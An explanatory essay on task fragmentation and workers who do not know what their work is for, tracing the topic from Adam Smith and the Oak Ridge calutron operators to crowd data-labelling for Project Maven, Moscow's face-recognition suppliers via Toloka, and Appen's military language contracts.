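# Work Divided So That Workers Cannot See Its Purpose

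## What does it mean to work without knowing the purpose?

Task fragmentation means dividing a job into pieces so that each worker does one piece and need not see the rest. It is common in factories, offices and supply chains, and it usually does no harm. But sometimes the worker cannot tell what the finished thing is for or who wants it. Someone who advances a plan without knowing its purpose is an unwitting participant in it. Economists have written about task fragmentation since the eighteenth century, and sociologists of work and historians of wartime secrecy took it up later. Online platforms now use it to hand out jobs that last a few seconds.

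In 1944, Ruth Huddleston, still in her teens, left a hosiery mill in Tennessee for a better job at Y-12, a plant in the new government town of Oak Ridge. She sat on a stool for eight hours in front of a metal cabinet covered in meters. When a needle drifted too far, she adjusted the controls to bring it back, and when that failed she called a supervisor. As she recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ruth Huddleston's Interview* (2018), her trainers warned her about the fines for talking and led her to understand that she would be helping to win the war. They did not tell her that the cabinet controlled a calutron, a machine that uses magnets to separate the scarce kind of uranium that can fuel a bomb from the common kind that cannot. Uranium from Y-12 went into the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

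### Four things a job can hide

Huddleston was ignorant of several things, and a worker can be ignorant of one without being ignorant of the others. A worker may not know who the client is, the party that wants the finished thing and pays for it, which may be far removed from the employer or website that hands out the work. She may not know the end use, which is what people finally do with the finished product or dataset. She may not know the other pieces of the job, or how they fit with hers. And she may not know whether the requester, which posts the task and receives the result, is a person or a program.

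That last question never arose for Huddleston. It arises now because an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions with software tools, can post a job and pay for it. A worker with doubts can ask a person why he wants the job done and hold him accountable for his answer later, but if she asks a program, she may get an equally fluent answer and have nobody to hold accountable for it.

A worker can know one of these four things without knowing the others. In an invented case, an app offers a courier five dollars to photograph the front door of a shop at noon. If the posting names a mapping company, she knows the client, but not whether the company will put the picture on a map or sell it to somebody else. If the posting says the picture is for a map and names no one, she knows the stated end use but not the client, and that use may be a cover story, a false or partial explanation that makes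 the work look ordinary. In either case, she cannot see that twenty other couriers are photographing the same door at other hours, so that the pictures together show when the building is empty. She also cannot tell from her screen whether a person wrote the posting.

Workers can also know the end use in more or less detail, which makes it the hardest of the four to pin down. Huddleston knew that her work was for the war, but not that it involved uranium, that the uranium was for a new sort of bomb, or that the bomb was for a city. One could say that she knew the purpose, which was to win, or that she knew nothing about it. The detail that matters is whatever might have changed a worker's decision, and that varies from person to person.

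### Smith, Babbage and Braverman

Most divided work hides little of its purpose from the workers. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop in which ten men split the job into about eighteen operations and together made some 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought an untrained man working alone might not make one pin a day, and certainly could not make twenty. He attributed the gain to practice, the time saved by not switching between tasks, and the machines that specialised workers use and sometimes invent. The men could see the pins being made around them, so none of them could have doubted what their work was for.

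Smith wrote that a large industry cannot fit all its workers under one roof, so an observer seldom sees more than one branch of it at a time, and people therefore underestimate how finely large industries divide their labour. The people working inside a branch have the same restricted view. Much later in the book, he worried that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his understanding, and he wanted the state to pay for some schooling as a remedy.

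Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating engines, added lower wages as a reason to divide work. *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) lists what each worker in an English pin factory earned. The man who tinned the pins got six shillings a day, and a boy who helped to make the heads got fourpence halfpenny. A single worker who did everything would need the tinner's skill, and the owner would have to pay him a tinner's wage even while he did the boy's work. Babbage estimated that pins made that way would cost three and three-quarter times as much. Dividing the job lets the owner buy only the skill each step requires. Babbage was concerned with cost, but it also follows that an owner has no reason to pay for understanding at a step that can be done without it.

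Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that twentieth-century managers created workers' ignorance and profited from it. He read Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", as proposing to separate the planning of work from its execution. A planning office studies the job, decides how to do each step, and gives the worker instructions. Management can then use what it alone knows to set the pace and the pay. The sociologist Michael Burawoy replied in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) that this left out why workers cooperate. In the Chicago engine plant where he had worked as a machine operator, they cooperated largely because beating the quota had become an absorbing game.

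The workers Braverman describes mostly lose knowledge of the method. A machinist who follows Taylor's instruction card still knows that the shop makes axles. Dividing the work hides its end use only if workers are also distant from the finished product or someone decides not to tell them.

### Three reasons for the silence

Workers' ignorance is sometimes a by-product of specialisation rather than anyone's decision. A firm that makes valves sells them to hundreds of customers, the person who packs them never hears where they go, and finding out would take more time than anyone thinks it is worth.

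In other workplaces the silence protects a legitimate secret, such as a military plan or a patient's identity. People will disagree about which secrets are legitimate, but a workable test is whether the worker would accept the secrecy if someone could safely explain the reason for it.

An employer may also keep quiet because workers who knew would object, ask for more money, or leave.

One way to separate these cases is to imagine that the employer tells the worker the purpose, certain that she will never repeat it. If her ignorance was a by-product, telling her only takes a few minutes. If it protected a secret, telling her does no harm, because the employer feared only a leak. If it was meant to prevent objections, telling her defeats the arrangement, because she can now object. The test is hard to apply from outside, since an employer with a real secret also gains a workforce that cannot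 object, and he may welcome both. People who label images for military clients, for instance, could be unaware of the purpose for any of these reasons.

### Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, is the standard case of ignorance by design, partly because of its size. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret personnel report. The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak and made roughly 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Allowing for turnover, he estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bombs up to August 1945, though some may have been counted more than once. Oak Ridge grew from farmland to a town of 75,000 in a little over two years, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge*. The department's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant* puts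 the operating staff at Huddleston's plant at almost 22,000 in August 1945.

Accounts differ on how many of those people sat at the dials. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* gives about 10,000 young women, while Alyssa Moore's National Archives post of the same title gives only a few thousand. Both may be right, because turnover was high. Graydon Whitman, a foreman, told an interviewer for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that his crew of fifty women ran forty-eight calutrons on each shift. If every crew was like his, the plant's 1,152 calutrons needed 1,200 operators a shift, which makes 3,600 over three shifts, or 4,800 with a fourth crew to cover days off. Wellerstein puts monthly turnover in Oak Ridge's operating plants at 6.6 per cent. At that rate, more than 10,000 people would have held those 4,800 posts within a year and a half.

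Explicit rules kept workers on the Manhattan Project from knowing its purpose. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes two of them. Employees could have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. Managers were to organise employees into small teams and forbid them to inspect or discuss one another's work. For the same reason, officials broke up blueprints so that no one person could learn much from them, and plant managers ordered raw materials in parts from several suppliers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called this compartmentalisation "the very heart of security".

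Y-12 enforced the rules in cruder ways. In the museum's *Gladys Evans' Interview* (2005), another operator remembered instructors who talked mostly about security during training, and posters that threatened a $10,000 fine and jail. Operators wore blue and the chemical workers next door wore white, so anyone who wandered stood out. She learned only many years later that her husband had been reporting on his fellow workers. Several women described colleagues who vanished from their posts, and the Park Service writes that this was often because they had been too curious.

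It is less certain what the operators were told about the product. The Park Service says that administrators gave them no clue. The National Counterintelligence Center says that officials made up an explanation for employees of the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, and calls it "plausible but inaccurate and misleading". A speaker in the museum's *The Y-12 Plant* says that trainers described the product as some sort of catalyst that would be important in the war, which may be that cover story. Huddleston and Evans don't mention it. Perhaps the story reached only some operators, or perhaps the two women had forgotten it after sixty or seventy years. The women agree that they knew it was war work but did not know what they were making.

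Seeing more of the plant did not necessarily help workers understand its purpose. Shortly before the end, Evans's supervisors let the operators climb up and look through a small window at what their machines produced, after warning them to take out their hairpins because of the magnets. She saw a band of light, like a rainbow, and could not imagine how it made anything. Rank helped more, as Whitman, the foreman, worked out what the material was before the war ended, though not how anyone would use it.

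Not knowing the purpose seems to have done no harm at the dials. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the calutron, had used doctoral students to run the machines at Berkeley and wanted to do the same at Oak Ridge, but labour was short and he accepted young women, many of them just out of high school. According to Moore, he then set up a friendly contest between the two groups, and the women separated more uranium. The Park Service's explanation is that the women reported faults to a supervisor, where a scientist would have stopped to tinker. Babbage and Braverman would both have recognised the arrangement. So would Burawoy, since Evans described her shifts as a challenge to get the highest reading out of the machine without tripping it. Ignorance did more harm in the laboratories. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the bomb could have come eighteen months earlier if scientists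 had been able to put two and two together, but "the two two's were in a different compartment".

Officially, project leaders wanted secrecy to keep Germany and Japan ignorant of the programme, to avoid spurring a German one, and above all to use the weapon by surprise. Nothing in the National Counterintelligence Center's account suggests that managers feared the operators would refuse to build a bomb, and perhaps few in wartime Tennessee would have. By the test above, this was mainly a secret that needed protecting. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, secrecy also had the overwhelming advantage of letting leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. When they needed money from Congress, they explained the purpose to three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June, and all seven kept quiet and gave their support. So the leaders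 could share the secret with people whose consent they needed, but they needed the operators' consent only to do the job.

The operators learned what their work was for when the public did, from the news of the bombing of Hiroshima. Huddleston was at work when someone announced it. Evans read about it in the local paper and did not know what an atomic bomb was. Patricia Hansard was ironing at home with the radio on, and dropped the iron. In the museum's *Patricia Hansard's Interview* (1965), she recalls President Roosevelt announcing a bomb on Iwo Jima, but Roosevelt was dead and the city was Hiroshima, so these memories are better evidence of how the news felt than of its details. She also guessed that no more than ten or twelve people at Oak Ridge had known, but Whitman's account makes that doubtful.

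The three women had mixed feelings afterwards, though three people who agreed to interviews cannot represent thousands. Hansard said the operators had not pried because helping the war was enough. Evans thought at first that it was just another bomb, and found the news eerie. Huddleston's first thought was that her boyfriend would be coming home. Then reports of the dead arrived. Moore quotes her as saying that she felt she had helped to end the war, "but I kept thinking I had a part in killing those people". In 2018 she still disliked the idea, though she thought somebody had to do such work. She also wondered why she and the others had never asked each other, even idly, what they were making. Her interviewer did not ask whether she would have taken the job if she had known its purpose.

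## How do microtask platforms divide a job so that no worker sees the whole?

A microtask is a piece of online work that takes seconds or minutes, and a microtask platform is the company whose site passes it from requester to worker and handles the pay. Managers at Oak Ridge used posters, coloured uniforms and informers to keep workers from working out what the whole job was. A microtask platform's layout has much the same effect, because the workers never meet and each sees only a few screens of the job.

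Researchers worked out most of the methods on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Microworking the Crowd* (Irani, 2012) traces the platform to the many duplicate product pages in Amazon's own shop. Engineers could not write software to find them, so they built a website where people checked pages from home and earned a small sum for each. Amazon later opened the site to other requesters, and its chief executive called it "human-as-a-service".

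### One box at a time

Suppose a client wants software that finds people in camera pictures. The client could be a carmaker whose cars should brake for pedestrians, or a police force that wants to follow someone through a crowd. Either way, engineers will train the software on photographs in which workers have drawn a tight rectangle, or bounding box, around every person. Both clients could order the same dataset, so the work would be the same.

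The client, or a firm it hires, starts by collecting photographs. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) used 328,000 from sources such as the photo-sharing site Flickr for a dataset that covers 91 kinds of object, including people. The marking is then divided among workers. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (Su, Deng and Fei-Fei, 2012) describes a system that splits up the work on each photograph instead of having one worker mark everybody in it. One worker draws a box around one object, another rates the box as good or bad, and another checks whether any object in the photograph still lacks a box. If so, the system issues a new drawing task, and the cycle repeats until nothing is left to mark.

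Su and colleagues divided the work this way to save money, as in Babbage's pin factory, not to keep anything secret. The median time to draw a box was 25.5 seconds, against 9 seconds to rate one and about 8 to check for missing ones. The usual way to catch mistakes was to have several people draw the same box and then reconcile the results, which multiplies the most expensive step. Using average times, Su and colleagues needed 88 seconds of labour per box, while two drawings and a check for missing boxes would have taken at least 117.

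Platforms offer a programming interface through which a requester's program can create thousands of tasks, collect the answers and settle the payments. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *TurKit*, built a toolkit on Mechanical Turk's interface that let a programmer put a question to people with a single line of code. In one example, the line requests 100 answers to a question about favourite colours. In twenty of their experiments, they paid $364.85 for 29,731 answers, a little over a cent each. The first answer to a one-cent task arrived after four minutes on average.

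A worker sees the job in a list, with a title, a requester's name and a price. In the system that Su and colleagues built, she first reads the rules and takes a short test on sample photographs, which corrects her at once if her box cuts off part of the object. For a person dataset, she might then see a photograph of a street with yellow boxes already drawn around two of the people. She is told to draw a box around one person who does not have one, including every visible part and as little else as possible. She clicks at one corner, drags the mouse to the opposite one, adjusts the edges and goes on to the next photograph. If everyone already has a box, she ticks a checkbox instead. If she doesn't know what the object is, she can look it up through links to Wikipedia and Google.

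The worker does not learn where the photograph came from, who ordered the boxes she draws on it or what they are for. In the researchers' trial, "people" was one of ten categories, along with bears, bottles and bookshelves. A worker who had just boxed some bottles would have had no particular reason to think harder about the people.

The worker who rates boxes sees less, since each of her photographs shows only one box. Her batch also includes boxes that the requester already knows to be good or bad, which she cannot tell from the rest, and he accepts the batch only if she judges them correctly.

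Requesters also give the same item to several people. For COCO, Lin and colleagues had eight workers list the kinds of object in each photograph and eight mark where each object was. One worker then traced the outline of each object, and three to five judged the tracing. Each person pictured in a COCO photograph was therefore shown to workers at least twenty times, though some of those workers may have been the same people. For *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (2017), three people classified each video frame but only one drew the boxes. When a question has a fixed set of answers, the requester's program can count the workers' responses and keep the most common one. Irani found that computer scientists call this answer "ground truth".

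The checking works fairly well. Su and colleagues inspected the results of their trial and judged 99.2 per cent of the boxes accurate. But *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) cites experiments with laxer checkers, in which crowd workers approved boxes whose overlap with the correct box was less than half the total area the two covered.

Finally, the requester's program reassembles the job. It discards the boxes that failed (38 per cent of the 6,861 in the trial), issues replacement tasks, and writes a file that lists the position of every box in every photograph. The pieces come together only on the requester's computer. Even then, the requester may not know the end use. Lin and colleagues made COCO as a general aid to research, for others to train on, so they could not have given the workers a full list of its uses.

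They also had little choice but to divide the work. Excluding the final checks, the labelling took about 85,000 hours by their figures, which is more than forty years of full-time work for one person.

### Find, fix and verify

A worker can draw a good box without any context, but writing is harder to divide. Little and colleagues had workers take turns on a text. One worker described a photograph of lightning, another improved the description, and others voted on whether to keep the change. After six rounds, a single misspelt line had grown into a detailed paragraph. The method also worked on deliberately blurred text, and after twelve rounds workers had deciphered almost all of one passage. But a bad early guess could mislead later workers, who saw the guess but presumably not how unsure its author had been.

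*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a Microsoft Word add-in of the same name that sent a writer's paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. By the team's rule of thumb, about 30 per cent of the work from open-ended tasks was poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, corrected a single spelling mistake. Another, asked to reword a phrase, put ten alternatives for one word into the sentence. Because of results like these, the team split the job into stages.

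To shorten a text, the program had ten workers read a paragraph and mark passages that could be cut, and it selected any passage that at least two of them had marked. Five others saw the paragraph with one selected passage highlighted and could rewrite only that passage. Five more reviewed the rewrites, with the changes marked in colour, and flagged any that broke the grammar or changed the meaning.

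Workers at each stage saw only part of the job. Those who marked passages for rewriting saw only a paragraph of the document, and they sometimes marked phrases that an academic introduction needs, such as "In this paper we argue that". Those who rewrote passages could not see one another's work. In a technical sentence with two matching halves, one worker cut the words in brackets from one half and another cut the main phrase from the other, so the halves no longer matched. Some proofreaders did not know that a GUI is a graphical user interface, so they could not tell that the author meant the plural. The final vote removed 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites, but it also removed 15 good ones.

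A requester will notice all of these losses. A missing plural spoils the product, so he has a reason to give the workers more context next time. But the grammar comes out just as well if they don't know who wants the text or why, so his results give him no reason to tell them.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that the author of the text is exposed too, because strangers read the document. They counted 362 workers who took part in shortening one of their test inputs, a rambling e-mail of 406 words.

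### How many people should look at one item?

Requesters give the same task to several workers because a majority vote is more reliable than a single answer. If each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, the chance that three workers are all right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent. The majority of three is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five workers, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time.

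The first two extra workers add 8.4 points to the quality of the majority answer and the next two add 5.3, while the number of people who have seen the item goes from one to three to five. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014) weigh this gain in quality against the risk of exposure in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*. If an item may contain something private, each viewer adds the same amount of risk, but each additional worker improves the majority answer by less. Quality minus risk therefore rises to a peak and then falls. In their example, which gives equal weight to a correct answer and to the harm of exposure, the peak comes at eleven workers.

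The table below applies this to the 70 per cent workers. Its last two columns subtract an invented penalty of one or two points, respectively, from the majority's accuracy for every person who sees the item.

| Workers who see the item | Majority is right (%) | Less 1 point per viewer | Less 2 points per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 73.7 |
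| 7 | 87.4 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| 11 | 92.2 | 81.2 | 70.2 |
| 13 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 67.8 |

With a privacy penalty of one point per viewer, the best number of workers also happens to be eleven, though nine is almost as good. At two points it drops to five, and above about four points it is best to ask one person and accept the mistakes. The best number therefore depends mostly on the weight given to the privacy of the person in the data, and the requester chooses that weight.

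The calculations also depend on workers making their errors independently. If a photograph is so dark that nearly everyone mistakes a coat stand for a man, asking more people only makes the wrong answer seem more certain.

Little and colleagues wrote a voting routine that reduces the number of people who need to see a task. It collects votes from three people, then from one more at a time until an answer has three votes. When workers are right 70 per cent of the time, this is as accurate as collecting five votes but needs an average of 3.9 people.

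Showing a photograph to eleven workers instead of one further reduces the privacy of the person in it, but none of the workers learns any more about what the photograph is for, because they all see the same thing.

### Cutting up the item itself

When an item is sensitive, a requester can divide it so that no worker sees it whole. Lasecki and colleagues describe systems for reading handwriting in which each worker types only some of the letters in a word and a program joins them. An earlier system for medical records had workers mark the fields on a blank form. A program then used those marks to divide real records, giving each worker too little to learn much about the patient.

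*CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) divides photographs among workers so that they can find private information without seeing the whole picture. It was designed with services such as VizWiz in mind, through which blind people send a picture to strangers and ask what is in it. About 7 per cent of some 47,000 VizWiz pictures contained personal information, such as a face or an address, often by accident. CrowdMask cuts a picture into sixteen pieces and asks workers whether each piece contains anything private. The program covers whatever they flag, then repeats the process with other workers, using six larger pieces and then three. Workers can spot a name badge in a small piece, so it is covered before others see the larger pieces they may need to recognise a face.

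To find out whether cutting up an image hides a person's identity, the team showed workers a face, or a piece of one, and asked them to pick the same person out of six photographs. About 60 per cent of those who saw the whole face chose correctly. The share fell to 13 per cent when the face was in three pieces and 7.9 per cent when it was in sixteen. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so the pieces seem not to have helped workers identify the person. The groups were small, however, and 13 per cent is probably two people out of fifteen.

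In a study with 4,134 workers, CrowdMask tended to cover too much rather than too little. When half the workers' votes were enough to cover a piece of a picture, it covered about 95 per cent of the areas it should have, but most of what it covered was harmless. Nine in ten of the people who saw the masked pictures could still answer the original question.

Cutting an item into fragments protects the person in the data by hiding what the worker would need to judge the job. Someone who types four digits from a form cannot tell whether a hospital is digitising its archive or a thief is reading a stolen file. But a requester can hide the contents and still state the purpose. Kaur and colleagues tried four versions of their instructions, and the one that told workers what question the picture would have to answer afterwards produced the best masking, at least on the three pictures they tried.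 Those workers knew the immediate goal, but they saw only fragments and could not check the goal against the picture, so a cover story would have worked equally well on them.

The protection fails if workers pool their pieces, which Lasecki and colleagues call reconstruction. They cite an estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together can identify 87 per cent of Americans, though none of the three would do so alone. They also ran experiments on how readily workers would help with such an attack. Protecting privacy is therefore a legitimate reason for a requester to want workers not to share their pieces, but a dishonest requester can also use it as an excuse.

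### Nicknames and non-disclosure agreements

Contracts also keep workers apart. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, draws on a year she spent mapping the platforms that collect and label data for AI companies. At least one firm usually sits between the client and the worker. The client hires a data-work company, which recruits people through its own site and posts the job as a project with a brief description or a nickname. Dias writes that the listing very commonly doesn't identify the final client. Workers who accept a task often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from talking about the work outside the platform.

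A project called "Spoofy Doo" on the platform of Telus, a data-work supplier, paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage. Dias could not find out who the videos were for. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, names Google as one of Telus's biggest clients, but that does not show that Google ordered this project.

A worker who knows the platform still knows little about the client. SOMO found at least thirty suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon used eighteen of them, and Appen, one of the largest, worked for all five companies except Google.

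Another project asked people in six countries for ten photographs and ten short videos of their own identity documents, including passports and gun licences. It paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. The listing gave no information about where the pictures would end up. Lasecki and colleagues worried about strangers seeing a client's private information, but in this project the client sees the worker's, and the worker does not know who the client is.

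Asking the requester does not help workers much. Irani found that workers on Mechanical Turk could write to a requester through a web form, but most requesters did not reply personally. One large requester told her, "You cannot spend time exchanging email," because reading a message cost him more than he had paid for the work. Requesters knew little about the workers either, recording them by alphanumeric code and sorting them by past performance.

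Workers can otherwise find out only by asking each other, but Appen's terms of use forbid discussing confidential information in outside groups or chats. Managers on the Manhattan Project had a similar rule. Workers join such groups anyway, for support and help with instructions, and Dias did her research by joining them. She argues for more openness but does not measure how many projects conceal their client. Some of the secrecy probably protects ordinary commercial plans, but a worker who sees only a nickname cannot tell which projects have such plans behind them. Dias also cites a report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly worked for the United States military, which was getting its data through Appen.

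## What have data labellers helped to build without knowing it?

In *Work the new digital sweatshops* (Zittrain, 2009), an article for *Newsweek*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described a cheap way to identify people who had protested against Iran's disputed election of June 2009. Iran's leaders could ask workers on Mechanical Turk to compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of all 72 million citizens, which he estimated would cost $17,000 per protester. In *The sinister powers of crowdsourcing*, Campbell (2009) explains that a worker would see a face from a protest and five pictures drawn at random from the national identity-card database. She would earn a few cents for saying whether any of them matched, without knowing what she had helped to do.

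In a paper that Jotwell quotes, Zittrain wrote that workers who do not know whom they are helping may be unable to judge whether what they are doing is right or wrong. An Iranian website was already offering rewards to anyone who could name people in protest photographs, and a Texan one let volunteers watch live cameras on the Mexican border, but those people knew whom they were helping.

His price looks too low. Showing 72 million faces five at a time takes 14.4 million tasks, so $17,000 would pay about a tenth of a cent for each, when the cheapest tasks on the site paid a cent. At a cent a task, the search would cost $144,000, unless the government could first rule out most of the population by sex, age or home town. Workers would also make mistakes, as many did in the face-matching test by Kaur and colleagues. If workers reported a false match in just one task in a thousand, the search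 for a single protester would produce 14,400 false matches, which somebody would have to check. A government could afford to search for a few leaders this way, but hardly for everyone in a crowd.

The same task can also serve a very different purpose. *Life in a clickshop* (Elisabeth Oppenheimer, 2010) describes how a group called the Extraordinaries used Zittrain's idea after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. They posted news pictures of people in Haiti, asked for pictures of missing relatives, and had volunteers look for matches. Someone who saw only the faces could not have told this project from the Iranian one.

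Zittrain's scheme was a thought experiment. In the cases that reporters have since documented, workers labelled examples to train software to search, rather than searching for anyone themselves. A box drawn once could then serve any number of searches, and the worker was a step further from the result.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which was meant to get AI into a combat zone within six months of being funded. According to Gizmodo, it first aimed to build software that could detect up to 38 kinds of object in drone video and so relieve the analysts who had to watch it. Google supplied some of the technology under a contract that ran through a partner firm, ECS. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, noted in an e-mail obtained by The Intercept (2018) that the terms prevented press releases unless both sides agreed. Google's part became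 public only in March 2018.

The labellers' role became public only in 2019, when The Intercept reported on e-mails showing that in October 2017 Google had sent raw overhead images, with labelling instructions, to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company later renamed Figure Eight. Workers labelled the images so that Google's software could learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Results came quickly over the next month, as engineers wrote better guidelines. Zittrain's article had also mentioned CrowdFlower, as a company that was finding online work for refugees in Kenya.

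Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role in an interview in September 2018. He said the workers had not known they were working for Google or for the military. Customers could choose to identify themselves, but "most of the time, it's kept anonymous." Former workers agreed. One said people were usually told the reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it, but not which company would receive the data. Another said Figure Eight named the final client in only a handful of cases, mostly academic studies.

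The Intercept does not say whether either of them had worked on the Maven images, so we can't be certain what the Maven instructions said. If they gave a reason like the one about the product, it was true, but it would have been just as true of a shopping app. The Intercept also does not say where the Maven labellers lived. Figure Eight had many users in Russia, Venezuela and Indonesia as well as the United States, so Russians may have helped the Pentagon analyse its drone footage.

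Of the three main cases, Maven has the firmest evidence linking the workers to the client, because Google's e-mails and a Figure Eight employee both confirm who ordered the labels and for which project. How the military used the labelled data is much less clear. In a statement reprinted by Defense News (2018), Google said that it was helping with object recognition on unclassified data, and that the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Its internal e-mails describe something more ambitious. According to Quartz's summary of Gizmodo's reporting, Google pitched a tool that would let a user click on any building in a city, see everything associated with it, and follow vehicles, people and crowds. That might still count as non-offensive because the software would not fire anything, but The Intercept says Maven was meant to help analysts sort video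 and choose targets.

The labels went into software for analysing drone surveillance, but outsiders cannot tell whether it ever helped to pick out a person or a building for attack, because the records that could settle the question are closed. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon was withholding all 5,000 pages about Google's work on Maven as "critical infrastructure security information".

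When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing to Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among the workers. Google's own employees had protested, and the company did not renew its Maven contract.

Google does not seem to have kept quiet to protect a military secret, since it said the data was unclassified. In September 2017 Black wrote to colleagues about "the need to keep Google under the radar". She was worried about the press and expected the story to come out eventually. Perhaps nobody decided to keep the labellers ignorant, since most clients on the platform stayed anonymous and Google only had to leave the usual setting unchanged.

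### Toloka

The closest thing to Zittrain's scenario happened in Moscow, where city cameras constantly scan faces for matches with a watchlist. Early in 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* reported that two suppliers of the system's software, NTechLab and Tevian, had been hiring workers through Toloka, a microtask platform then owned by the Dutch arm of the Russian search company Yandex. Since at least 2019, Toloka had hosted tasks that trained face recognition.

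Some tasks involved drawing boxes around human bodies or identifying what a person in a short clip was doing. Others required workers to submit pictures of their own faces. One offered fifty cents for five photographs from people of "Afro, Latino [or] Asian" heritage. Face recognition is generally less accurate on faces that are not white, partly because its training data contains too few of them. A worker who sold her photographs was therefore helping the software to recognise people who looked like her.

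The Bureau found workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh who had done tasks for one or other company. They could learn little about the purpose from the tasks, but they could often see the name of the company that had posted the work. In the Maven case, by contrast, workers could have guessed that the pictures came from the air but did not know who wanted them. Knowing the name helped little, because NTechLab is just another technology company to most people in India or Bangladesh, and Toloka also passed on work for makers of self-driving cars, search engines and online shops. A worker in India whom the Bureau calls Santosh was worried to learn that his tasks for NTechLab might have contributed to political surveillance.

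Workers in Africa gave a different account. For *Serving Putin*, Arends (2024) interviewed five past and present Toloka freelancers. One, a South African, said they "weren't told who the clients were". Both accounts may be accurate if some requesters showed their names and others did not. Arends does not report that any of the five had worked for NTechLab or Tevian, so the interviews are better evidence of how little Toloka told its workers than of who trained Moscow's cameras.

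The European Union imposed sanctions on both companies over their links to the police. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) states that each company worked with Moscow's information technology department to develop the face recognition system, and that the department passes the system's data to the police. The police used the system to monitor and arbitrarily detain journalists and opposition activists who had joined peaceful protests, and to track down men trying to avoid the draft. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in prison in February 2024, the system helped the police identify people who mourned him in public. The Russian human rights group OVD-Info counted at least 19 detentions, including that of a woman who had laid flowers.

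The link between a worker's boxes and any one of those arrests is still unproven. NTechLab presumably used the labels to improve its products, since it had no other obvious reason to buy them. But a company can sell software to many customers, and the Bureau did not trace any batch of labels into the version that Moscow installed. NTechLab told Reuters in 2023 that the Moscow metro no longer used its software. It declined to comment on the rest of the city and said that customers manage the software themselves.

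Toloka's replies to the Bureau were mostly about which of its companies had done the business. It said that NTechLab and Tevian had a contract with its Russian subsidiary, and that none of its Swiss, EU or American companies had ever served either client or taken money from them. The distinction mattered because EU companies may not provide services to firms under sanctions, and workers had posted recordings and a screenshot suggesting that the tasks continued after July 2023. Toloka was moving its Russian clients to a separate platform at the time, and called the volume of work for the two companies during the move "immaterial". Yandex's Russian arm confirmed that it was still working with NTechLab.

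In July 2024 the Dutch parent company sold its Russian business. The following month Toloka told Arends that it had no Russian clients and had "never done business with sanctioned entities", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier reply unless "we" excludes the Russian subsidiary. Toloka did not claim in any of these replies to have told workers what their labels were for.

### Appen

Appen, a company founded in Sydney in 1996, sells text and speech data used to teach computers languages. Its latest annual report puts its workforce at a million people. The Bureau's reporters investigated Appen next, in a story also published by the Pulitzer Center as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). They saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020, all for language projects.

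Appen did work for the Rivet Joint, an American spy plane that can intercept communications from 150 miles away and that flew near Venezuela six weeks before US forces went in to capture the country's president. Appen's work was worth $145,000, less than one per cent of the total. The reporters who covered the work do not know whether the data helped to process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the crew.

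Two other contracts mention Somali. One was for a database of transcribed telephone conversations used to build speech recognition. The other was for an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies". Too little Somali data existed to train such systems well, and sanctions made it difficult to hire people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. The US military has been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007, and the monitoring group Airwars estimates that US forces have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there.

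One of the transcribers, whom the reporters call Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and began working for Appen in Kakuma, a refugee camp in the Kenyan desert. He worked on Somali projects on and off between 2015 and 2018. He typed exactly what he heard, including interruptions and background noise, and if he made mistakes the work came back. The recordings were short and unconnected. One might be about somebody in a market, and in the next someone might say the city was not secure. He did not know who the client was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was about.

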